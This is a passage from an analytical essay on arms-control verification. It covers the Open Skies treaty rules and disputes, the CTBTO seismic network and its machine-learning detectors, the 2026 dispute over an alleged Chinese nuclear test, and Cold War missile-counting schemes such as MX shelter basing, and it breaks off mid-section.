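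The Soviet government kept calling the plan an intelligence operation. Eisenhower did not deny this in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956), writing, "Surely that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary". A month earlier, American U-2 spy planes had started flying over the Soviet Union without permission.

### The 1958 conference on surprise attack

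Experts from ten countries, five from each alliance, met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December 1958 to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The dates come from *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack* (Sobolev, 1959), a Soviet letter to the United Nations. The delegations never agreed on an agenda. The Soviet side wanted to combine inspection with disarmament, while the Western side wanted to discuss inspection techniques. US officials had argued beforehand about what their delegates could discuss. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958) described the main open question as whether the delegates could discuss limits on forces at all.

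Soviet broadcasts, collected with TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), called flights over the whole of both countries unrealistic until the final stage of disarmament. The Soviet government instead offered flights over two smaller areas. One reached 800 kilometres to each side of the line between the two alliances in Europe, and the other covered part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. The broadcasts also accused the Americans of wanting to learn about Soviet rockets. *Conference at Geneva* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted the chief Soviet delegate, Vassily Kuznetsov, as telling reporters when the talks broke up that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack".

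Secret American papers from the same year suggest that the complaint was more than propaganda. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which prepared the US position, concluded that observation alone gave very inadequate protection against a massive surprise attack, particularly by missiles. It considered observation more useful for preventing an accidental war or warning of a local attack with conventional forces. The group also thought the United States might gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced arrangement for access to each other's territory. A CIA forecast, *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), predicted that Soviet negotiators would see this too and be reluctant to give up their advantage in information about the other side's forces.

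The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records a warning from George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who chaired the working group, after he returned from Geneva. He said an inspection system would show the Soviet Union how the United States deployed and protected its striking forces, and how ready they were. If the system then failed to warn of an attack, it would have given the Soviet side a great net advantage. The American delegation had meanwhile been handing out papers praising such a system.

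Coe and Vaynman later expressed Kistiakowsky's fear as the security condition in their model. Kistiakowsky proposed combining inspection with limits on arms, so that nobody's safety would depend on split-second warning. The Soviet delegation had been demanding something close to this. Eisenhower accepted the difficulties but still thought flights worthwhile. He argued that even a country planning a massive surprise attack would have to prepare troops to move into the devastated areas, and that aircraft could detect those preparations.

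### The rules of the 1992 treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It entered into force on 1 January 2002. Eisenhower had proposed almost unlimited photography, but the 1992 negotiators set numerical limits on nearly everything. The figures below come from the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002). The last column gives an assessment of each rule's effect.

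| Rule | What the treaty requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The United States must accept up to 42 flights a year, Russia and Belarus together 42, Germany, Britain and France 12 each, Portugal 2 | Both: regular looks, but too few to follow anything |
| Flight distance | At most 5,000 or 6,500 km over Russia and Belarus, and 3,000 to 4,900 km over the United States, depending on the airfield | Both |
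| Access | Any point on the host's territory | Reassurance |
| Notice | 72 hours before arrival, and the route at least 24 hours before take-off | Limits targeting, at some cost to reassurance |
| Flight path | No circling, and no crossing the same point twice, unless both sides agree | Limits targeting |
| Host observers | Two monitors and an interpreter, plus one monitor for each sensor station | Both |
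| Certification | All parties may take part, and all must be able to buy the sensors | Both |
| Resolution | 30 cm for photographs and video, 50 cm for infrared, 3 m for radar | Limits targeting |
| Data in flight | No transmission from the aircraft | Limits targeting |
| Copies | Any party may request them | Reassurance |

When the United States and Russia were both members of the treaty, a US team that wanted to photograph bases in northern Russia, for example, had to notify Russia and every other party at least 72 hours before it arrived. On arrival, the team submitted a mission plan with the route. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and the aircraft could take off no sooner than 24 hours after the team had submitted it. The team had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving. Russia could ask for a different route because of weather, airfield conditions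 or a breach of the rules, but its changes could not put any part of the country out of view.

Russia could also insist on providing the aircraft. In that case, the Americans inspected the sensors before take-off and sent representatives on the flight. When the visitors brought their own aircraft, the Russians inspected it. Its sensors stayed covered on the way in and out, and the covers could be removed only from outside the aircraft. The host also had to provide a calibration target near the airfield, and either side could ask the crew to fly over it to check that a sensor was no sharper than the treaty allowed.

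Through these checks, the observing country could show what its cameras were able to record, and the host's monitors could confirm when the cameras were running. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control over information. Spy satellites do not give the country being watched this kind of evidence.

### What a flight could give an attacker

The first distribution of flights gave the United States eight a year over Russia and Belarus, or about one every six and a half weeks. A camera could cover up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft, so even a 6,500-kilometre flight could photograph at most 650,000 square kilometres, about 4 per cent of Russia. The radar could cover a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide, or about 1 per cent of Russia on the same flight.

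The 24 hours between the mission plan and take-off also protected mobile launchers, because in that time a launcher can drive far from its base or its crew can park it in a shed. More time passed after the flight before anyone could use the pictures. The flight crew could not send anything from the air, and the two sides had to seal the film in its container. The treaty allowed up to ten days for developing the film but set no minimum, so a country in a hurry could have had its pictures soon after its aircraft returned.

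The same notice would help a government hide a small violation, though a day is too short to hide an army or a half-built base. Open Skies therefore worked best at detecting the kind of preparation Eisenhower had in mind. A missile force can prepare to fire with few signs visible from an aircraft, as the 1958 working group had warned.

The resolution cap contributed less to security than its prominence suggests. The treaty allowed a resolution of 30 centimetres, several times finer than an analyst needs to see that a silo door is open. The cap kept fine technical detail out of the pictures, but a camera at the limit could still show a fixed base clearly. The film labels gave the aircraft's position only to the nearest hundredth of a degree, about a kilometre from north to south, but an analyst could get much better coordinates by matching the picture to a good map.

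The radar rule was stricter. It limited resolution to three metres by one technical measure, which in practice meant that the radar could separate two reflectors only if they stood at least five metres apart. For roughly the treaty's first four years, until the end of 2005, a country could use infrared sensors, which record heat and can work at night, only with the host's consent.

The flights would have added little to a nuclear first strike. Russia and the United States already knew where each other's silos were, and the notice period protected mobile launchers. The treaty covered only land and territorial waters, which excluded submarines patrolling the open ocean. Bomber bases and command centres were more exposed, but satellites could also see them.

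### Disputes and withdrawals

Member states made 67 flights in the first treaty year and 74 in 2004. The disputes that later damaged the treaty were mainly about where the aircraft could fly.

From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted civil air traffic. The US government called the limit a violation. The treaty text supports that view, since the distances in the annex apply to flights from each airfield and include no separate figure for Kaliningrad. Russia's decision to change a rule on its own was a more serious problem than the loss of coverage, which was probably small. In theory, a 500-kilometre flight with cameras reaching 50 kilometres to each side covers 50,000 square kilometres, more than three times the area of Kaliningrad.

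The Georgian dispute was about where the treaty's border rule applied. Under the treaty, aircraft must stay ten kilometres away from the border of any neighbouring state that is not a party. Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that broke away from Georgia, as independent states in 2008, and then applied the rule to them. Most governments regard both regions as part of Georgia, which is a party, so in their view the rule did not apply. The consultative commission that handles complaints decides by consensus, so any single member can block a ruling.

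Russia also turned down an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise in September 2019. Russia had complaints too, including that Turkey had refused a flight near Syria and over NATO air bases in February 2016. A host that prohibits a flight must send every party a written explanation within seven days, so all parties at least learn of the refusal.

President Donald Trump announced the US withdrawal on 21 May 2020, citing Russian violations, and it took effect on 22 November after the six months' notice the treaty requires. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their pictures of Russia to Washington. In January 2021, Russia said they had not done so and announced its own withdrawal. The Biden administration told Moscow that May that the United States would not return, and Russia left in December.

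The right to copies of the images reassures everyone while all the rivals are members. After the United States left, its allies could still photograph Russia, but Russia could no longer photograph the United States. Russia was reasonably concerned that these allies would share their images with the United States. The treaty allows the images to be used only for its own purposes, but Russia could not check what an ally did with a copy.

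The treaty continues with 32 parties, and its commission still meets in Vienna. Twenty-eight belong to NATO, and the others are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. In the original allocation, the United States and the Russia–Belarus group had to accept 84 of the 225 flights a year. Members can keep crews trained and aircraft certified, which would make the arrangement easier to revive, but in 2026 most of the flights they can make are over friendly countries. The only nuclear-armed members left, Britain and France, are allies.

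### The argument over its worth

Critics in the United States argued that satellites had made the flights redundant. American spy satellites can photograph a country without permission or notice, and good commercial satellite images are now about as sharp as those from the treaty's cameras. Critics also thought Russia gained more from the flights. They said the United States, an open country with good satellites, learned little new, while Russian crews got low, clear views of American bases and infrastructure. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said in 2020 that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan conventional missile strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the United States in 1955. Pompeo published no evidence with his claim, and the treaty's notice rules would not have prevented such use, because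 fixed sites such as power stations cannot be moved before a flight.

Defenders answered that the treaty was mainly for countries without the best satellites. The first allocation gave countries other than the United States 20 of the 28 yearly flights over Russia and Belarus. Ukraine received none, but it could request copies of the pictures from every flight. In 2019 its government opposed a US withdrawal because it feared it would know less about Russian troop movements. Flights were also cheap, and Britain paid about £50,000 for each of its missions. The US government seemed to accept part of this argument when it promised to share some intelligence with European allies to make up for the loss.

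Open Skies pictures were also useful in diplomacy. Governments are often unwilling to show spy satellite images because they reveal how good the satellites are. Open Skies pictures revealed no such secret, so allies could show them to the country that had been photographed and discuss them with it.

A government that agrees to let a rival's officers fly over its bases, with its own officers on board, shows that it is willing to accept scrutiny. Satellites don't provide this signal, because governments can't refuse them. It is hard to measure how much this reassured anyone, and it did not prevent Russia from invading Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, while it was a treaty member, or Ukraine again in 2022, after it had left. Critics of the treaty are probably right that the United States lost little information by leaving. Its defenders have the better case for smaller countries, which lost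 more from Russia's departure than from the United States'.

### AI and a limit meant for human eyes

The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects that are "distinguishable as separate objects". In 1992 that meant objects a person could tell apart on black-and-white film. The treaty caps the camera's resolution, but its only limit on what a country does with the pictures after the flight is a general rule that they be used solely for the treaty's purposes.

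The work of processing photographs used to be a limit too. The CIA expected Soviet negotiators in 1958 to argue that processing photographs of such large areas would take too much work and time to be practical. Detection software has largely removed that obstacle, even for a small national team comparing a flight's photographs with those from earlier years.

A 30-centimetre cap does little to hinder vehicle-recognition software. A 12-metre lorry is 40 times as long as the smallest detail the camera can separate, which gives a classifier plenty of information. At the radar's three-metre limit, the lorry is only four times as long as the smallest detail and is much harder to tell from a missile launcher. To keep software from recognising vehicles, negotiators would therefore need a camera cap much closer to the radar's, which would also make the pictures less useful to human analysts.

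AI can also make an image look sharper than the cap permits. When software sharpens a single picture, the extra detail is a guess based on its training data, so a launcher identified from that detail could easily be a false alarm. Combining several overlapping pictures can recover some real detail, because each one samples the scene slightly differently. The ban on circling reduces the number of such pictures, but neighbouring frames still overlap.

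A related argument arose in 2016, when Russia asked to put digital sensors on one of its observation aircraft. Some critics said this would let it collect more precise intelligence than other members, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. Under the treaty, the sensors had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit, other countries could help certify them, and all members had to be able to buy them. None of these safeguards covers how the images are analysed. The commission can update the sensor rules by consensus without amending the treaty, but a rule about software would be difficult to enforce because monitors have the right to follow the film into the developing laboratory but not to the analysts' computers.

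Unlike with satellites, the host can get a copy of the pictures. It can run its own detectors on them to find out roughly what a rival could learn, then move or cover whatever shows up. It cannot test software that does not exist yet, so Daley's worry about stored data applies here too, especially to fixed sites.

The shared copies could also help settle disputes over whether an image is forged. A government faced with an embarrassing satellite image can now claim that its rival made it with AI. That claim would be harder to make about an Open Skies photograph, because the government's own officers were on the aircraft and it can compare the photograph with its own copy.

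## The nuclear test-ban network: one data stream for every member

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number mattered, Daley writes, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle such cases, but they could also spy while they were there. The talks failed, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which only inspectors could check.

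In Daley's account, each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. No seismologist had calculated either one. An invented example shows how far both were from certainty. Suppose instruments pick up 100 unexplained tremors in a year, and one of them is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 3 per cent chance of picking the test, and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If better instruments can rule out 90 of the tremors as earthquakes, three inspections have a 30 per cent chance, a much bigger gain than four extra inspections would bring. A ban can also work without certainty in any one year. With a 30 per cent chance of being caught each time, a country that held one secret test a year for ten years would have only about a 3 per cent chance (0.7^10) of escaping every time.

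In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but arguments over verification, accusations of cheating and mutual distrust kept the treaty out of force until 1990. In the meantime each side carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size anywhere, opened for signature in 1996. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors and sends their data to every member.

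### The stations

The network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The numbers below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, to help fix an event's place, depth and size | 120 | 110 |
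| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |

The first three technologies (seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound) can locate an explosion within minutes or hours, but a large chemical explosion produces much the same waves as a small nuclear one. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and after an underground test, some of it has to leak out and drift to a station before it can be detected.

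China had one of its infrasound stations certified in 2025. The last American station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, followed on 5 October 2026, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. The article puts the whole network at about 90 per cent complete.

A certified station can still break down. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified by the end of 2025, but the network first achieved full underwater coverage in July 2026, after a repair announced in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that in 2024 the primary seismic stations delivered about 88 per cent of the data they should have, and the auxiliary ones about 84 per cent. It also gives the annual budget, about $139 million.

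### From a tremor to a bulletin

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes the several stages a seismic signal passes through before it becomes an entry in the CTBTO's bulletin.

The stations send their recordings over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. There, software compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set threshold. Because this method doesn't depend on the signal's shape, it works for any kind of sudden signal but can miss a faint one. Many stations use an array, a group of sensors spread over the ground, to detect fainter signals. In theory, sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so combining 16 can make a station four times as sensitive as a single sensor.

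A program called Global Association then looks for places and times at which a single event could have caused arrivals at several stations. It works in three rounds, and the last produces an automatic list known as SEL3. Human analysts check this list, correct it and add to it to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin first appeared on the automatic list. Analysts find the others, sometimes by searching the recordings from scratch. The bulletin still leaves out many small events. Kitov estimates that for a large area in and around western China, the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

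### Who draws the conclusion

The CTBTO gives its members the raw data and the bulletins, about 14 terabytes a year, and leaves them to judge whether a country has broken the treaty. Coe and Vaynman suggested nearly the opposite for sensitive inspections, a third party that sees everything and reports only a verdict. Nuclear test monitoring doesn't need such secrecy because the recordings reveal so little.

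If the United States accuses Russia of a nuclear test, other governments can examine the evidence themselves, as with Open Skies photographs. Russia cannot easily call the evidence a forgery because it has its own copy. The United States also cannot leave out a station whose readings don't fit the accusation, because every other member has those readings too. Equipment at the stations authenticates the data so that members can detect tampering, including by the host country.

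Equal access to data is less valuable to a country with no seismologists. The CTBTO trains analysts, supplies software and helps members set up national data centres, two of which opened in 2025. Its newest analysis software builds on a program that the US government developed for its own use and later donated. A member that distrusts Washington might reasonably worry about using it, but experts from 25 national centres have been testing the latest version, and a country can also analyse the raw data with its own tools.

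### NET-VISA

NET-VISA is a machine-learning system that the data centre developed as an improvement on Global Association. It combines a model of the physics with a search for the set of events that best explains all the detections, according to Shashkin (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. It handles events in rock, water and air. The comparison follows Bayes' rule:

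P(events | detections) ∝ P(detections | events) × P(events)

The left side is the probability of a proposed set of events, given what the stations detected. The right side multiplies the probability that those events would produce those detections by the probability assigned to the events before anyone looked at the data.

In this simplified example with invented numbers, three stations each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small explosion at a certain place. Noise produces a detection at the right moment 1 per cent of the time. Before anyone checks the data, the chance of an event there at that time is 1 in 10,000.

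- If all three stations register an arrival, the score for an event is 0.0001 × 0.8³, or about 0.00005. The score for noise is 0.01³, or 0.000001. An event is about 50 times as likely.
- If only one station does, the score for an event falls to 0.0001 × 0.8 × 0.2², or about 0.000003, while noise scores about 0.0098. Noise is about 3,000 times as likely.

The lack of a detection at two stations is therefore evidence as well. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If a place has hardly ever had an earthquake, and the system starts with a 1 in a million chance of an event there, noise becomes twice as likely as an event even when all three stations register an arrival. A government planning a secret test could choose such a place, so the designers have to be careful about how much the system relies on past earthquakes. Shashkin's 2025 work was on adding longer-term expectations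 of this kind to the software.

In an early account, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the system missed 60 per cent fewer events than the original software. If the original software misses 40 of every 100 events that end up in the bulletin, the new system would miss 16. *NET-VISA from Cradle to Adulthood*, a history of the project, also reports a large reduction in missed events, and says the system found some events that analysts had overlooked.

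A program can miss fewer real events simply by reporting more events overall, so the number of false events it reports matters as much as the number it misses. False events are hard to count here because testers usually treat the analysts' bulletin as the truth, and a real event that the analysts missed then counts as a false alarm until someone checks it.

A successor, SIGVISA, has a clearer result. NET-VISA starts from the arrivals that the older detector picked out, so it cannot recover a signal that the detector ignored, whereas SIGVISA works directly on the recorded waves. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found significantly more events than existing systems at the same precision (the share of reported events that are real). Many of the additional events were small, and SIGVISA's average location error was a quarter of that of existing systems.

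NET-VISA has been slow to enter daily use. In June 2023 a conference talk, *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), still described it as moving toward that goal. It now produces its own automatic list alongside the older one, and analysts use it as one of their tools.

### Templates and neural networks

Another method compares new recordings with the waves from a known earlier event. Events near each other produce similar waves at the same station, so a match can reveal a signal too faint for the ordinary detector. Kitov writes that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. In several trials, analysts checked the resulting lists and confirmed enough new events to enlarge the bulletin by 50 to 70 per cent.

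Template matching produces many false detections at first. In the 2026 study, Kitov let each station register one detection a minute, or 1,440 a day. The software kept only detections that agreed across stations, which left 30 events from three days of data. More fundamentally, the method cannot find an event in a place with no earlier event to compare it with.

Neural networks can get around this because they learn what seismic waves look like in general. For this reason, Ross, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Seismic Phase Detection with Deep Learning*, trained one on hand-labelled recordings from Southern California. Mousavi, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *CRED*, used 500,000 recordings from Northern California, half of them earthquakes and half noise. Their detector's F-score, which combines the share of earthquakes found with the share of detections that are real, was 99.95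 per cent, so at most about 1 detection in 1,000 was false. At a working station nearly all of the recording is noise, so a larger share of detections would be false, as in the search for mobile launchers. However, an analyst can discard a false event in minutes.

Both detectors were trained on data from well-instrumented parts of California, and neither result shows how well a neural network would recognise a muffled explosion recorded 700 kilometres away in Central Asia. Results on the CTBTO's own data are scarce. In September 2025 a CTBTO panel, *Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), was still asking how to build such methods into the agency's software. The agency planned a workshop on the subject for May 2026 (Chi, 2025, *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

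### North Korea's six tests

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. This is good evidence that it can detect tests of ordinary size. But North Korea announced the explosions and used one well-known site, so the detections are weak evidence of how the network would perform against a country trying to hide a small test.

CTBTO executive secretary Robert Floyd says the network can detect explosions above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (CTBTO, 2026). SWP notes that the seismic stations were meant to detect explosions above 1,000 tonnes, so the network is more sensitive than planned.

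### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, the US government accused China of a much smaller test. DiNanno, a State Department under secretary, said in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had hidden it by "decoupling" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Decoupling means setting off the device inside a large underground cavity, which weakens the waves that reach the surrounding rock. He also said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

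Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this in his denial, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, and Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

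The two CTBTO statements are compatible, but a reader of the first could easily have thought it cleared China. The second makes clear that the network had detected something it could not identify.

The main evidence for an explosion is the type of seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake usually produces stronger shear waves because rock slides along a fault. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the pattern of an explosion in the recording, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one station has a good recording. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

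SWP takes the suspicion more seriously and reads the two signals as an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity. That is possible, but Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, which reposts part of an article in *Science*, notes that earthquakes can also come in close pairs. The CTBTO's coordinates also give the collapse theory little support, because they are nearly 60 kilometres apart and a cavity collapses where the explosion was. Such weak signals are hard to locate, so the distance may be an error, but then the positions are too uncertain to tie the events to the test site. SWP places them beneath the site, while JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese institute, puts them roughly 100 kilometres away or more.

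Estimates of the yield depend heavily on whether the explosion took place in a cavity. SWP cites a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes, which assumes the explosion was in solid contact with the rock. If it was in a cavity, the real yield is the apparent yield multiplied by the muffling factor.

| Assumed setting | Reduction in the signal | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 10 tonnes |
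| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt, the best on record | 70 times | 700 tonnes |

The tunnel figures are from Kitov, who draws on chemical explosions, and the others are from a US National Academies report that Liang cites. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock, which makes the salt figure unlikely. SWP argues that the event was probably nuclear because 200 to 400 tonnes would be too large for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives. But this figure already assumes a cavity, mainly because a hidden test is suspected, and the argument is much weaker at 10 tonnes.

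Kitov used template matching to search the region's data again for 21 to 23 June 2020, a three-day window he chose because he had only the date of the alleged test, 22 June. The official bulletin listed one event in the area for those days, which was too strong to be the alleged test. His search found 30, including 12 on 22 June, though no analyst had reviewed them. Twenty of the 30 fell within the same nine hours of the day, which he takes as a sign of mining and other industry. The search shows how much activity in the region falls below the bulletin's limit, which makes it harder to identify one faint signal as a bomb.

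CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive. Images from other years show new tunnels and drilling at the site, but SWP points out that similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had further intelligence.

It is also unclear why the event came up again after almost six years. One guess, in a newspaper column republished by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), is that AI had become better at telling explosions from earthquakes, but neither US official gave this as a reason.

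The shared data made the dispute much narrower, though it did not end it. Within two weeks, the accuser, the CTBTO and a foundation in Norway agreed that something had shaken the ground at 9:18, but disagreed about what it was. Without the network, other governments would have had only the conflicting claims of Washington and Beijing.

### Little use to an attacker

The CTBTO shares its data almost as soon as the stations record it. Sharing a count of mobile launchers that quickly would be dangerous, but sharing seismic data does little harm because a nuclear weapon on a truck, in a silo or aboard a submarine gives off no seismic waves until it explodes. The network can show that a country has tested a weapon and roughly how powerful it was, but not where the country keeps its other weapons. Its location estimates can be off by tens of kilometres. They mostly point to well-known test sites,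 and destroying one, such as Lop Nur in China, would not disarm the country.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the network raises the chance of detecting cheating and leaves the value of an attack almost unchanged. Better software doesn't change this, because detecting more faint tremors doesn't help locate launchers. The closest to an exception are the hydroacoustic stations, which pick up whale song and presumably some ships, but 11 fixed stations are far too few to track submarines across the world's oceans.

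The data has some military value because it can reveal that a rival is developing new warheads. Governments may also be more suspicious of seismologists than of the shared network. China has held Youlin Chen, an American who has studied underground nuclear tests, on spying charges since November 2024, according to supporters and a US lawmaker quoted in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). If his research was the reason, China treats some seismic work as espionage even though it hosts CTBTO stations.

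### Small tests and missing inspectors

A cavity could in principle hide a much larger explosion than the one alleged in 2020. If it reduced the signal by a factor of 20, a 10-kiloton test would look like a 500-tonne one. But digging the cavity would be a huge job. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton test needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, a 10-kiloton test would need a radius of about 43 metres. The tester would also have to keep radioactive gas from escaping through cracks, and could not be sure beforehand how well the cavity would muffle the blast.

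Very small tests are easier to hide but less useful. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton can help improve more advanced designs.

At familiar sites, explosions much smaller than 500 tonnes can be detected. Liang cites a 2020 estimate that templates from past tests could reveal a new underground explosion of a few tonnes or less. Identifying it would still be difficult. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the United States set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to get better at this. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion was in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear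 test.

Inspectors could do more to settle a case like the one in 2020 by surveying the rock for a cavity, drilling into it, and testing for argon-37, a radioactive gas that an underground nuclear explosion produces. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

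The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify Russian and Chinese compliance. Their vote helped keep inspections, the treaty's strongest means of verification, out of use. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty, and the United States now accuses China of a violation that inspectors might have been able to check.

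It is probably too late to settle the dispute over the 2020 event, which PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, thinks is hard to resolve after so much time. Argon-37 loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so none would be left to find. The CTBTO has continued to prepare for future inspections and chose Namibia to host a full field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

Countries could also invite each other to their test sites without waiting for the treaty. The Biden administration offered the other four long-established nuclear powers a visit to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group, wants technical talks with both countries on voluntary measures against very small tests, according to the group's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The network depends on its members' payments, and SWP reported in August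 2026 that the US contribution for the year was still outstanding.

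## Counting missiles without revealing where they are

Unlike shared seismic data, a list of missiles can help an attacker choose targets. American and Soviet negotiators, and later Russian ones, therefore looked for ways to let each side count the other's missiles without always revealing where they were.

### SALT and the rule against interference

The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, froze each side's number of long-range missile launchers. These were silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. Missiles are easier to hide, and the agreement did not limit how many a country could keep in storage.

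Each government checked the other with its own satellites and other sensors, known as national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's systems, for example by blinding a satellite, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, such as hiding a new silo under a roof.

The rule protected a satellite regardless of how its owner used the pictures, which showed the silos' positions as well as their number. Revealing the positions did little harm in 1972, because few missiles were accurate enough to destroy silos reliably.

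SALT II followed in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Morić and Korda, both countries still kept to its terms until 1986 and used satellites, intercepted signals and human sources to monitor each other's construction, missile tests and deployments. The Reagan administration then renounced its "no-undercut" policy towards the treaty. Some members of Congress feared that this would fuel the arms race, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Forgoing SALT* (1986).

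### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

By the late 1970s, keeping missiles in known positions had become a serious weakness. US defence secretary Harold Brown told senators that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten any fixed target. In hearings published as the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *MX Missile Basing Mode* (1980), he said the Soviet Union could aim two warheads at every American Minuteman silo and still have more than 4,000 left.

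On 7 September 1979, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would build a large new missile, the MX, and keep moving it among many shelters. He called the system both survivable and verifiable, in a clip shown in Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate*.

The plan was for 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters, mostly in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have a cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about 1.8 kilometres apart along a road, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. A covered transporter would back up to each shelter in turn and leave the missile in one of them. Simulators would make other shelters appear to contain launchers too. An observer could watch the whole trip and still not know which shelter held the missile.

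An attacker would then have to aim at all 23 shelters to be sure of destroying one missile. Aiming two warheads at each of the 200 missiles in ordinary silos would take 400 warheads, while aiming even one at each shelter would take 4,600. Each MX carried ten warheads, so the attacker would use up 23 warheads for every ten it destroyed.

Planners also had a fallback if they lost confidence that the missiles' locations were still secret. Some or all of the transporters could drive around constantly and dash to a shelter when sensors detected an attack. Brown rejected a cheaper design with vertical shelters because moving the missiles among them took so long that a single leak could have exposed the whole force.

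### Letting Soviet satellites look inside

The shelters created a new problem, because a country that can hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters can also hide 400. The Soviet Union would have wanted proof that each cluster contained only one. The Pentagon therefore designed several checks for Soviet satellites:

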